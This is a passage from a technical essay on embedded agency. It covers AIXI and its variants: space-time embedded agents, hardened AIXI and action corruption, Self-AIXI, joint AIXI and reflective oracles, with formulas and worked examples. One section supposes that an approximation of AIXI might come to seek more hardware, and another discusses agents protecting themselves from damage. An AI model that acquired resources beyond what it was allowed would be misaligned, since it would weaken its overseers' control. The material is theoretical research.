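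Soares accepts that someone can always invent a game that punishes a particular agent, but points out that the trader treats every robot alike, including AIXI*tl*, and asks only for a visible commitment. A commenter objected that the winning program succeeded because its author knew the rules.

Another commenter suggested a way for AIXI*tl* to win. The robot could treat each output of AIXI*tl* as a new program, run it once, and then restore AIXI*tl* from a backup. This might satisfy the trader if the backup was stored somewhere the trader did not mind. But AIXI*tl* would still not represent the backup as containing its own program, so it would have no reason of its own to protect the backup.

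The game therefore refutes one claim about AIXI*tl* without showing that some other general learner would do better. Hutter proved that AIXI*tl* is superior to every other agent with the same limits on program length and running time, but this stops being true once others in the world can read the agent's code.

### From space embedding to space-time embedding

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the remaining protections in two stages. They call the first stage *space embedding*. The agent's code and memory now form a single object, the policy $\pi_t$, which the environment stores. At each step the policy produces a candidate for the next policy, $\pi'_t$, and the environment returns the actual one, $\pi_{t+1}$:

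$$V(\pi_t,\text{past})=\sum_{\pi'_t}\pi_t(\pi'_t)\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid\text{past},\pi_t,\pi'_t)\big[\gamma_t u+V(\pi_{t+1},\text{new past})\big].$$

The first sum runs over the candidates that the current policy might produce, and the second over what the environment might do with them. The model no longer needs separate actions and observations. If a camera detects a red light, the environment can write "red light" somewhere in $\pi_{t+1}$. It can also write something false there, delete an old entry or install a different program. Unlike AIXI and AIXI*tl*, an agent in this model can also predict welcome changes, such as its engineers installing faster code.

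If the environment can read an agent's code, then for any agent there is an environment that recognises its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1. Orseau and Ring conclude that no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

Under space embedding, an outside machine still does the calculation, instantly and without mistakes. The environment could then overwrite the result, which would have much the same effect as a mistake. But the agent could not run out of time, overheat or build itself a better processor.

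In *space-time embedding*, the outside machine is gone and the environment does all the computing. The policy becomes a set of bits, and the environment's own laws turn these bits into the next ones, just as physics turns one state of a real computer into the next. The agent's step and the environment's step merge, so one sum is enough:

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big],\qquad \pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}}V(\pi_1).$$

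Here $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of the agent's earlier states, $\pi_{1:t}$ adds the current state, and $\Pi^{l}$ is the set of starting programs with at most $l$ bits. The length is limited because nothing is known about the environment before the first step, and the best starting program might otherwise be infinitely long. The limit applies only at the start, and afterwards the program can grow as large as the environment allows.

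The equation above has only one maximum, taken before the world starts running, whereas AIXI's formula has one at every step because AIXI makes a choice at every step. Orseau and Ring accept that, as a result, only whoever writes $\pi_1$ exercises "genuine choice". The environment computes everything the agent does later from those initial bits. The programmers are also part of the environment, so even their choice follows from its initial conditions.

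Orseau and Ring describe this world as a Turing machine in which the agent's tape is one of the working tapes that the environment reads and writes. In Hutter's original model, the agent had a private tape that the environment could not access.

### A pattern that has to survive

Their other illustration uses a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. The agent is a square block of cells, and its designer chooses which of them start alive. The cells around the block can start in any state. One small pattern inside the block is the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 at each step while that pattern exists and 0 after something destroys it.

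The danger comes from gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid and can break up whatever they hit. The best starting block is the one whose heart survives longest in expectation. If $l$ is large enough, that block may need machinery that detects gliders, learns where they come from and moves the heart out of their way. For a block of 10 by 10 cells, the definition ranks all $2^{100}$ possible starting patterns, or about $10^{30}$.

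The heart may drift away from its original cells, and eventually it may be impossible to tell where the agent ends and the rest of the grid begins. The definition still works, because the utility function can take the whole grid as input. The agent also doesn't have to know what its utility function is, since a block could protect its heart very well without containing any description of a heart.

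### Which faults the models can express

These models differ in which parts of the agent they expose:

| Model | Memory | Program | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Exact | Fixed | Perfect |
| Forgeable memory | Environment can change it | Fixed | Perfect |
| Overwritable code (2011) | Exact | Environment can change it | Perfect |
| Self-modification (2016) | Exact | Only the agent can change it | Perfect |
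| Space embedding | Environment can change it | Environment can change it | Perfect |
| Space-time embedding | Environment can change it | Environment can change it | Part of the environment |

The last model treats the stored score's flip from 0 to 1 as an ordinary transition between states of the agent, to which $\rho$ assigns some probability. It treats a damaged line of code or a processor that adds two numbers wrongly in the same way. It can also represent faults that have already happened, since $\pi_{<t}$ contains what the memory held before the flip.

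This lets the designer calculate how much an agent should check itself. Suppose a program earns a utility of 1 per step until a fault ruins it, and nothing afterward. Another program spends a tenth of its effort on checks that repair every fault immediately, so it earns 0.9 per step forever. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the checking program is worth $0.9/0.01=90$. The program without checks is worth about 50 if the chance of a fault is 1 percent per step, and about 99 if the chance is 0.01 percent. The designer should include the checks if faults are more common than about one in 900 steps.

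But the designer does this calculation from outside, with access to the sequence $\pi_{<t}$. The agent may not be able to do it, because the running program has only its present state $\pi_t$. If that state contains the flipped score, the original 0 may not be stored anywhere. The equation doesn't specify what the program should conclude from its present state, or even that it should have beliefs. A block of cells that avoids gliders because of a false theory ranks above one that understands gliders but loses its heart sooner.

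Orseau and Ring acknowledge that any embedded agent that calculates the consequences of its actions has to take into account that this calculation is itself a physical process with consequences. Their framework avoids the problem of self-reference by scoring each program on how well it does. The best program "may, or may not" reason about itself, to whatever extent helps it in its environment. Similarly, it might doubt its memory, or it might simply copy it three times and go with the majority.

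Wyeth and Hutter object more broadly that space-time embedding may assume too little to be a useful theory of intelligence, though they agree that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness. AIXI's separation from its environment is unrealistic, but it allows Hutter to prove that AIXI's predictions converge. Without such structure, nearly everything depends on $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about the $\rho$ of our own universe. They also concede that their framework might be a step backward for narrow AI, because it hides the loop of actions and observations that makes an agent's behaviour easy to analyse.

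The objection seems fair if the equation is meant to explain how an intelligent agent thinks. The equation is more useful as a statement of what a designer is trying to achieve, because it does not assume that any part of the agent is outside the world.

### Proving that a successor is safe

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) moves the reasoning back into the running agent. The agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A component that the agent does not fully trust suggests alternatives, each with a formal proof that it is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and acts on the suggestion only if the proof is valid.

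A suggestion may be to rewrite the agent's own code. To evaluate it, the agent considers what its successor, with policy $\pi'$, will do with its next observation $o'$:

$$EU(o,a)=P'(*)\cdot EU'_{*}+\sum_{o'}P'(o')\cdot EU'(o',\pi'(o')).$$

$EU(o,a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ after observation $o$, and $P'(o')$ is the probability that the successor observes $o'$. $P'(*)$ is the probability that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so that the successor does not observe and act normally. $EU'_{*}$ is the expected utility in that case.

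If an agent and its successor both act only on proofs, the agent has to show that whatever the successor proves is true. When both use the same mathematical axioms, this means proving that those axioms never lead to a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The agent therefore can't justify even an obviously safe rewrite, a problem that Fallenstein and Soares call the *Löbian obstacle*, after the logician Martin Löb.

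Adding an axiom that the successor's proofs are trustworthy makes matters worse. Suppose the agent's goal is that somebody presses a button at some point, no matter when. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or prove that the button will be pressed anyway, so it waits. Every successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Without the axiom, the agent can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button at once.

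One partial solution gives each successor slightly weaker axioms, which the stronger system can prove sound. An agent that starts seven levels up can justify seven rewrites and then has to stop. Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising method that allows unlimited rewrites but lets the agent trust only certain kinds of proof. They leave a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

An agent can fail to prove its successor reliable without doubting itself, because lacking a proof is different from assigning a positive probability to error. The term $P'(*)$ comes closer to representing self-doubt because it can include a future fault in the successor's memory or processor, but it does not include a fault in the check the agent is carrying out now. If a processor error makes the agent accept an invalid proof, the agent takes the suggested action as though the proof were valid.

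## A version of AIXI that recomputes its own past actions

Hutter and Cole Wyeth, a University of Waterloo doctoral student whom he advises, disagreed about Hutter's comparison of AIXI with human dualists. People can learn that thinking is physical by putting electrodes in a brain and watching behaviour change, but the two could not agree on whether a similar experiment would teach AIXI the same lesson. Wyeth reports that they eventually traced the disagreement to slightly different definitions of AIXI. The definitions differ only once something has interfered with AIXI's actions. Wyeth's essay *Free Will and Dodging Anvils*, which LessWrong's *AIXI* page dates to 29 August 2024, compares them and argues that under one of them AIXI could learn to leave the anvil alone.

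### Two ways to continue after an altered action

AIXI is the policy with the highest expected reward from the first step onward. This definition determines what it does after every history it can produce, but not after an *off-policy* history, which contains at least one action the policy would not have chosen. In the two-button game, the agent always presses left first when it is in control, so what it would do after a first press of right has no effect on its expected reward. The definition therefore needs an extension to cover cases where something else presses right on the agent's behalf. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge this gap in a footnote.

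The simple extension updates AIXI's beliefs on the recorded history as it stands, then picks the best action from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a less skilled friend play a video game and then taking over the controller. The new player learns nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's bad moves, and AIXI likewise learns nothing about its own hardware from the bad actions in its history.

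The other extension ignores the recorded actions and works out what AIXI would have done. It computes AIXI's first action, adds the first stored percept, computes the second action from those two, and so on up to the present:

$$a^*_t=\pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1e_1a^*_2e_2\dots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}).$$

The star marks a recomputed action, and the agent's next action is $a^*_t$. AIXI must break ties by a fixed rule so that the same percepts always lead to the same actions. Orseau and Ring's test for forged records uses the same calculation, but it compares the recomputed actions with the recorded ones. This agent discards the recorded actions and compares the recomputed ones with what it perceives its body doing, for example through a camera pointed at its arms.

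Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, calls this agent *hardened AIXI*, after the hardening of electronics against radiation, and credits the idea to Hutter and himself. He suspects that it is closer to human memory than the simple version is. Perhaps we store only percepts, such as the sight of our hands moving and the sound of our own speech, and later reconstruct the choices behind them, though Wyeth admits that his argument for this is far from rigorous. A more radical version would drop the inner choices and predict only the visible actions. *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, takes a similar approach with an agent called Self-AIXI.

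### A magnet near the wire

Suppose a robot chooses at each step which of its two arms to raise. It gets a reward of 1 when the left arm goes up and 0 when the right arm does, and a camera shows it which arm rose. The robot's computer sends each choice along a wire to the arms and to the record of its actions. At steps 2 and 4, engineers hold a magnet near the wire, which swaps left and right before the signal reaches either the arms or the record. The robot can see the magnet before choosing.

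The robot considers three environments, which differ only in how the arms respond:

| Environment | What the arms do | Length | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | The chosen arm always rises | 3 bits | 1/8 |
| Slips | The other arm rises one time in four, with or without the magnet | 5 bits | 1/32 |
| Magnet | The other arm rises whenever the magnet is there | 6 bits | 1/64 |

At step 1 the robot chooses left and the left arm rises. This leaves the weights of "sound" and "magnet" unchanged and multiplies the weight of "slips" by 3/4, to 3/128. At step 2 the robot computes left again, but the magnet changes the signal. The record stores "right", the right arm rises, and the reward is 0.

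Simple AIXI compares the recorded "right" with the right arm that it saw go up. "Sound" gave this match a probability of 1, "slips" gave it 3/4, and "magnet" gave it 0, because in the "magnet" environment an incoming "right" would have raised the left arm. The weights become 1/8, 9/512 and 0, so the robot is 88 percent sure that its arms move as it commands. This is correct for *recorded* actions, but the robot needs to know what happens to the actions it *computes*.

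Hardened AIXI recomputes its choice at step 2 and gets "left". But it saw the right arm rise, which has probability 0 under "sound", 1/4 under "slips" and 1 under "magnet". The weights become 0, 3/512 and 1/64, so the probability of "magnet" is 8/11, or about 73 percent.

| After step | Simple AIXI: sound / slips / magnet | Hardened AIXI: sound / slips / magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% / 18% / 9% | 73% / 18% / 9% |
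| 1 | 76% / 14% / 10% | 76% / 14% / 10% |
| 2 | 88% / 12% / 0% | 0% / 27% / 73% |
| 3 | 90% / 10% / 0% | 0% / 22% / 78% |
| 4 | 93% / 7% / 0% | 0% / 7% / 93% |

When the magnet returns at step 4, hardened AIXI calculates that choosing right will raise the left arm with probability 0.84. It chooses right, the magnet changes this to left, and the robot gets its reward. Simple AIXI chooses left and gets nothing. It will make the same mistake every time the magnet returns, because its record will always show "right", which explains the missing reward.

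Wyeth gives a more realistic example, which he credits to Samuel Alexander. A robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits and makes it misbehave. Simple AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

### The equivalence theorem

Wyeth calls a change between the action that the policy chooses and the action that the body performs *action corruption*. He describes it with a function

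$$f(a'_t\mid a'_{<t}\,a_t,\,e_{<t}),$$

which gives the probability that the body performs $a'_t$ when the agent chooses $a_t$, given the actions performed so far and the percepts so far. In the magnet example, $f$ swaps the action with probability 1 when the magnet is present and otherwise leaves it alone.

One can describe the same fault as part of the environment. Let $\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ be the probability that the environment $\mu$ sends the percepts $e_{1:t}$ when it receives the actions $a_{1:t}$. The *extended environment* $\mu_f$ receives the chosen actions, corrupts them and passes the results on to $\mu$:

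$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}\,a_i,\,e_{<i}).$$

The sum covers every sequence of actions the body might have performed. If $\mu$ is "sound" and $f$ is the swap, then $\mu_f$ is "magnet".

Wyeth's theorem states that hardened AIXI with corrupted actions in $\mu$ receives any given sequence of percepts with the same probability as an uncorrupted AIXI in $\mu_f$. Rewards are part of the percepts, so the expected reward is the same too:

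$$V^{f\circ\text{hardened}}_{\mu}=V^{\text{AIXI}}_{\mu_f}.$$

Here $f\circ\text{hardened}$ stands for hardened AIXI with its actions passed through $f$.

The proof starts with the probability that the body performs the actions $a'_{1:t}$ and the percepts $e_{1:t}$ follow. This is $\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})$ times one factor for each step, and each factor averages $f$ over the actions that the agent might have chosen. Hardened AIXI is deterministic, so only its recomputed action $a^*_i$ contributes to that average. Adding up over all the actions that the body might have performed gives

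$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}\,a^*_i,\,e_{<i})=\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a^*_{1:t}).$$

The right-hand side is the probability that an uncorrupted AIXI receives those percepts in $\mu_f$, since it would choose the actions $a^*_{1:t}$. The last step works because the recomputed actions depend only on the percepts. Simple AIXI's choices also depend on the corrupted actions in its record, so its sum does not reduce to $\mu_f$.

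The theorem doesn't require a camera. Without one, hardened AIXI would still receive the same percepts as AIXI in $\mu_f$, but both would have less evidence about the fault. If the camera shows every performed action, the percepts identify those actions, so the two cases also match action by action.

Wyeth interprets the result as showing that hardened AIXI deals optimally with computable action corruption. Computability matters because $\mu_f$ may otherwise fall outside AIXI's hypothesis class, and AIXI could then fail to learn it. "Optimally" here means only as well as AIXI would do. The only property of AIXI that the proof uses is determinism, and Wyeth notes that a version holds for any deterministic policy, including a foolish one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes cases in which an unlucky choice of programming language makes even AIXI misbehave drastically.

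### From the magnet to the anvil

The theorem covers faults that have a definite corruption function, but it doesn't show what the robot will expect from a kind of damage it has never experienced. Wyeth relies on an informal argument about simplicity to address this. Before engineers give the robot powerful actuators, they let it learn about the outside world and tamper with its computer in harmless ways. The tampering affects its arms through the same laws of physics that the robot has already learned. A program that contains those laws needs few extra bits to describe how a magnet or a loose wire disturbs the arms. The simplest such program should also predict that crushing the computer disturbs them permanently.

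The supervised tampering that Xia proposed in *The Problem with AIXI* worked only if the record held AIXI's intended actions. Hardened AIXI can recompute those actions, which would complete the proposal. Tampering is also better evidence than a narrow escape. Martin and colleagues proved that survival can never make AIXI raise the probability of a hypothesis with a lethal risk relative to an otherwise identical one without it, but a robot whose arms have just been swapped keeps running and can learn from the swap.

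However, a single magnet is unlikely to be enough. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose for illustration that the general rule "damage to this computer makes the arms misbehave" takes 25 bits, while listing the separate causes of trouble takes 10 bits each. Both fit everything the robot has seen. After two kinds of tampering, the list is five bits shorter than the rule and therefore 32 times as probable. After three kinds, the rule is 32 times as probable as the list, and after four it is 32,768 times as probable. The list doesn't cover anvils, so the robot's caution depends on whether its engineers have tampered in enough different ways.

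The training also has to come before the danger, because a robot that finds an anvil before it is trained has no advantage over simple AIXI. Wyeth accepts this and asks for some "paternalistic" guidance from engineers. He also expects a working system to need other tricks.

Even a robot that has learned the general rule will avoid permanent corruption only if it expects corruption to reduce its reward. Once corrupted, its choices no longer control its arms. In the magnet example, a robot with limp arms earns no reward, so it has a reason to avoid corruption. But if a laboratory gives its robot a reward of 1/2 per step whatever it does, losing control of its arms doesn't reduce its reward. Wyeth writes that the anvil could *possibly* lead to zero reward forever, and the argument works only if the robot considers that likely enough to avoid the anvil.

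The evidence from tampering might also lead the robot to conclude that its choices have no effect and that it is only watching, because the physics of its computer determines what its arms do whether or not anyone is tampering. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a similar worry about AIXI in 2011. He thought AIXI would then act erratically, because it would consider only the unlikely cases in which its choices mattered.

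Wyeth replies that AIXI's hypotheses receive its actions as a free input. When nobody is tampering, a program that copies this input predicts the arms perfectly. A program that tries to predict them from the computer's physics will sometimes be wrong, since no program in the class can compute what AIXI does. If the physics-based program gives each movement a probability of 0.9, 100 undisturbed steps multiply its odds against the copying program by $0.9^{100}$, or about one in 38,000. During tampering, the copying program fails, and a program that copies the input except when something interferes does better than both. Wyeth concludes that hardened AIXI believes it has free will exactly when it does. He adds that a hypothesis in which no choice matters should not affect AIXI's decision anyway, because it gives every action the same value.

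### What the robot still takes on trust

Hardened AIXI can represent faults in its actuators, but it assumes that its stored percepts are intact and its recomputation is exact, so it can't represent errors in either.

Hardened AIXI depends heavily on its stored percepts, as a fault in the magnet example shows. Suppose that after step 4 a stray error changes the stored percept from step 2, so that it now shows the left arm up and a reward of 1. Hardened AIXI recomputes its actions from the altered percepts and gets left at all four steps. It actually chose right at step 4 because of what it had seen at step 2, but that evidence is gone. The recomputed actions now all match the percepts, which show the left arm up four times. The probability of "magnet" drops from 93 percent to zero, and "sound" rises to 93 percent. The next time the magnet appears, the robot chooses left and loses the reward.

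The discarded actions would have helped here, because the record still contains "right" for step 2, which doesn't match the altered picture of a raised left arm. Simple AIXI keeps this entry but would have to attribute the mismatch to the arms or the camera. The radiation example has the same weakness, since radiation that flips bits on the way to the robot's arms can also flip bits in its stored percepts. The theorem covers only the first kind of error.

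Arithmetic errors are more complicated. Suppose the processor once chose the right arm when the correct answer was the left. If it has worked properly since then, the recomputation gives left, the stored percept shows the right arm up, and the robot treats the mismatch as interference with its arms. It has detected a past miscalculation but misidentified the cause. A permanent fault may escape notice, because the processor can repeat the same mistake when it recomputes the action. If only the recomputation is wrong, the robot will infer interference with its arms when there was none.

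### Limits on computing power and anthropic reasoning

AIXI is uncomputable, so no physical machine can recompute its past actions exactly. Wyeth argues that recomputing them makes AIXI no harder to approximate in principle, although after $t$ steps an approximation would take about $t$ times as long.

An approximation of AIXI that gained computing power would find some of its earlier actions worse than the ones it now computes. It might treat those actions as corrupted, notice that corruption became rarer as its hardware improved, and start seeking more hardware. Wyeth considered this possible but could not prove it, because the approximation might not converge steadily. A reader of the essay objected that such an agent would find an upgrade harder to predict than damage, and Wyeth agreed that the question was open.

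By July 2025 he no longer believed that the theory of AIXI could directly address limits on computing power, because an agent with unlimited computation never has to ration its thinking or use a calculator. He still thought that studying approximations of AIXI might help.

Wyeth also says that hardened AIXI seems inherently unable to do *anthropic reasoning*, in which an observer draws conclusions from the fact that it exists and can observe. He isn't sure whether this would cause problems in practice or is only a philosophical objection. Bensinger pointed out that people also learn about themselves from what happens to others. Hardened AIXI, however, might see computers all around it and never consider that it could be running on one, unless someone had interfered with its actions.

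## Versions of AIXI that predict their own actions

Hardened AIXI works out its past choices exactly, but when it plans, it still assumes that it will keep choosing the best action. Other variants have to predict their own actions. Such an agent can suspect that it won't act as it now intends, but it may still have no way to suspect that its memory is false.

### Why AIXI cannot predict itself

AIXI's hypotheses cannot describe both AIXI and its surroundings, because they are all programs and no program can carry out AIXI's predictions. Suppose some program could predict the next bit exactly as AIXI does. A second program could then run the first and always print whichever bit it considered less likely. AIXI would mispredict the second program's output forever, even though it is supposed to learn every computable sequence, so the first program cannot exist.

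A stronger computer does not solve the problem by itself. If AIXI and its hypotheses can both consult an *oracle*, a device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer, then the contrary program can consult it too, and the same problem arises for programs that use the oracle. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, points out that this happens with every deterministic oracle.

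The process that produces AIXI's actions lies outside its hypothesis class. Predicting those actions is therefore not a realizable problem, and the theorem that AIXI's predictions converge does not apply.

### Self-AIXI and the reluctant swimmer

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps two separate sets of beliefs. One is AIXI's usual mixture $\xi$ over environments. The other is a mixture $\zeta$ (zeta) over policies that the agent might be following:

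$$\zeta(a_t\mid h_{<t})=\sum_{\pi}\omega_\pi(h_{<t})\,\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t}),\qquad a_t=\arg\max_{a}Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t}a).$$

The weight $\omega_\pi$ (omega) of a policy rises when the policy predicts the agent's recorded actions well. $Q^\zeta_\xi$ is the expected reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. Unlike AIXI, Self-AIXI optimises only the present action.

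AIXI plans from scratch at every step. To save effort, Catt and colleagues' Self-AIXI instead improves its behaviour slightly, learns to predict the improved behaviour, and builds on that. In their experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI beat one of AIXI in three environments and tied in two.

Self-prediction also lets the agent learn that it misbehaves in certain places. Suppose the robot at the nuclear disaster site can stay outside a radioactive room for a reward of 0.6, or go in, where handling the waste correctly earns 1 and a slip earns 0. It assigns probability 3/4 to being "steady" (always handling the waste correctly) and 1/4 to being "erratic" (slipping half the time). Going in is worth 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875, so it goes in. If radiation makes it slip, it rules out being steady, and the value of going in falls to 0.5. The robot then stays outside, unlike simple AIXI.

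This caution can make Self-AIXI miss a better outcome. Wyeth describes an agent on an island that would like to reach another one. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump in and swim. Self-AIXI jumps only if it thinks it is more likely than not to swim once it is in the water. If it initially gives swimming a probability of 0.4, it stays on the island and never finds out that it would have swum.

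Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's, but they assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that the agent's expected shortfall from optimal behaviour cannot be much larger after an action it avoids than after the actions it takes. They conjecture that this condition holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that the condition essentially assumes the conclusion, because it amounts to knowing that the agent will act well after an action it has never taken. The proof also requires the policy class to contain Self-AIXI's own policy, and Catt and colleagues left finding such a class to future work.

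*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the first assumption by making Self-AIXI act at random a small fraction of the time, so that it eventually tries everything. Kim and Lee show that the agent comes as close to optimal as the designer likes if the exploration rate is low enough. They still need the true policy to be in the class. Random action also means that the swimmer will sometimes sink. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current situation, and an agent that has already drowned easily meets that standard. Catt and colleagues had chosen a weaker standard for their own theorem, noting that agents that satisfy the strictest ones are certain to die.

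Kim and Lee's main proposal, AIQI, predicts only the agent's own future reward after each action, without modeling the environment or the policy. It depends even more on which policy produced its history. If the history came from another policy, AIQI may learn how much reward that policy would go on to collect, and choose badly as a result. Kim and Lee prove that this can happen in cases where AIXI would learn to act optimally from the same history.

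### Joint AIXI and the environment that copies

Self-AIXI still treats the agent and the environment as separate, whereas *Joint AIXI* applies a single universal distribution $\xi_U$ to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter studied Joint AIXI because Wyeth could find no solid proof of the common claim that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, and this seemed the most direct way to make AIXI embedded.

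Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ now has to predict the actions too. Its weight, once the agent has settled on action $a_t$, is

$$w_i(h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

In AIXI's version of this formula, the actions are to the right of the conditioning bar, as inputs that hypotheses don't have to predict. Here, an action counts as evidence about what kind of world the agent is in. Philosophers call this way of choosing *evidential decision theory*, because it judges an action partly by what taking it would indicate about the world.

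Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on about the simplest environment possible. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward is a copy of the last action:

$$\mu_{\text{id}}(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }e_t=a_t,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

AIXI has no trouble here. If the copying program starts with a weight of 1/1024, the probability AIXI assigns to the whole sequence of correct percepts is always at least 1/1024, whatever the actions. AIXI can therefore assign the correct percept a probability of 1/2 or less at most ten times.

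Joint AIXI has no such floor, because its hypotheses must predict actions as well as percepts, and "copy the last action" predicts only the percepts. If a program copies perfectly but treats the actions as coin flips, its likelihood halves at every action, falling by a factor of $2^{100}$ after 100 actions. Programs that predict the actions better can overtake it even if they are wrong about the percepts.

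Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to show that, for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's distribution gives the correct percepts a probability that goes to zero. At infinitely many steps, the distribution gives the next percept a probability that stays clearly below 1, even though the environment has only ever copied.

An adversary picks these actions by consulting the distribution's own predictions. Wyeth and Hutter allow for this worst case because joint AIXI's real actions also come from outside its hypothesis class, which leaves little basis for restricting those actions. But a deployed joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and nobody has shown whether it would choose ones like the adversary's. If it settled on always pressing 1, for example, the whole record would be computable and it would learn the environment in the ordinary way.

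### What normalisation repairs

The repair is to scale up the probabilities of the possible next symbols until they add up to one:

$$\hat\xi_U(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{\xi_U(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{x'}\xi_U(x'\mid x_{<t})}.$$

With this change, if the interaction never ends, the predicted probability of the percepts that actually occur approaches 1 in every deterministic environment, however the actions are chosen.

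Normalising fixes the predictions without changing the ratio between the probabilities of the correct and wrong percepts, so joint AIXI cannot have been expecting the wrong percept. At a bad step, it might assign 0.7 to the correct percept and 0.001 to the wrong one, leaving 0.299 unassigned. Normalising raises the probability of the correct percept to 0.999. If missing probability means death, as Martin and colleagues proposed, an unlucky joint AIXI would keep expecting to die in a world that only repeats its actions back to it.

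Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. They also have no guarantee of fast learning like the one AIXI has. The theorem covers predictions about the results of actions the agent has taken, so it does not show that the agent chooses well.

### An oracle for questions about its own users

In 2015, researchers at MIRI found a way around the contrary program, with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A query to this *reflective oracle* names a machine $T$, an input $x$ and a threshold $p$, and asks whether $T$ prints 1 on that input with probability greater than $p$. The machine $T$ may use the same oracle. For each machine and input there must be a number $q$ with

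$$\Pr(T\text{ prints }1)\le q\le 1-\Pr(T\text{ prints }0),$$

and the oracle answers yes if $p<q$ and no if $p>q$. If $p$ equals $q$ exactly, it may answer at random.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows how random answers let the oracle handle the contrary program. The program queries the oracle on whether it will print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would always print 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always print 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the threshold at which the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

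A machine can use such queries to find any of these probabilities by repeatedly halving the range. If $q$ is 0.3, the oracle answers no when asked whether $q$ exceeds 1/2, yes for 1/4 and no for 3/8. This puts $q$ between 0.25 and 0.375, and seven more queries narrow the range to less than a thousandth. A machine with the oracle can therefore calculate the mixture over all such machines, so the mixture belongs to the class of machines it combines.

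The agent can also use the oracle to choose its action. Suppose it can press left or right, and the values of these actions, $V_{\text{left}}$ and $V_{\text{right}}$, lie between 0 and 1. A machine can print 1 with probability $\tfrac12(1+V_{\text{left}}-V_{\text{right}})$, and the agent presses left if the oracle answers that this probability is more than 1/2. If the two values are equal, the oracle may give either answer, and the agent acts on it.

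*Reflective AIXI* is AIXI with this enlarged hypothesis class. Its environments can contain equally capable agents, including copies of itself, and its learning problem is realizable again. Wyeth and Hutter think the approach is perhaps underappreciated. Some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, so a program can approximate reflective AIXI. Wyeth and colleagues prove that a class of such agents can learn to play against one another in any computable game, even if none of them knows the rules at the start. They also use the oracle to build a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, the example that Catt and colleagues lacked.

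Reflective AIXI, however, is not uncertain about its own policy. It can reason about itself, but when it plans, it still assumes that it will choose well.

The oracle also removes the missing probability. Suppose a machine prints 1 with probability 0.6, prints 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle's probability $q$ for printing 1 must lie between 0.6 and 0.7, which divides the missing 0.1 between the two outputs. A reflective agent therefore cannot represent death as a gap in its predictions, so its designers would need to add an explicit death percept.

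### The copying environment with a reflective oracle

Kusum's August 2026 paper, written under Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar's supervision, returns to the rule that joint AIXI's distribution failed to learn. It proves that $\xi^O$, a predictor with a reflective oracle, learns the rule even if an adversary chooses all the other bits.

The proof solves the problem of the half-finished hypothesis neatly. Kusum completes the rule by borrowing the predictor's own forecasts. The new hypothesis says "copy the last action" at every percept and agrees with $\xi^O$ at every action. It belongs to the class because machines in the class can calculate $\xi^O$. At the actions it does exactly as well as the predictor, so strange actions no longer count against it. All that remains is the difference at the percepts, and this gives

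$$\sum_{t}\log_2\frac{1}{\xi^{O}(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}\le K+C,$$

where $K$ is the length of the rule's description in bits and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the rule. If $K+C$ is 20, the predictor can give the correct percept a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times, ever.

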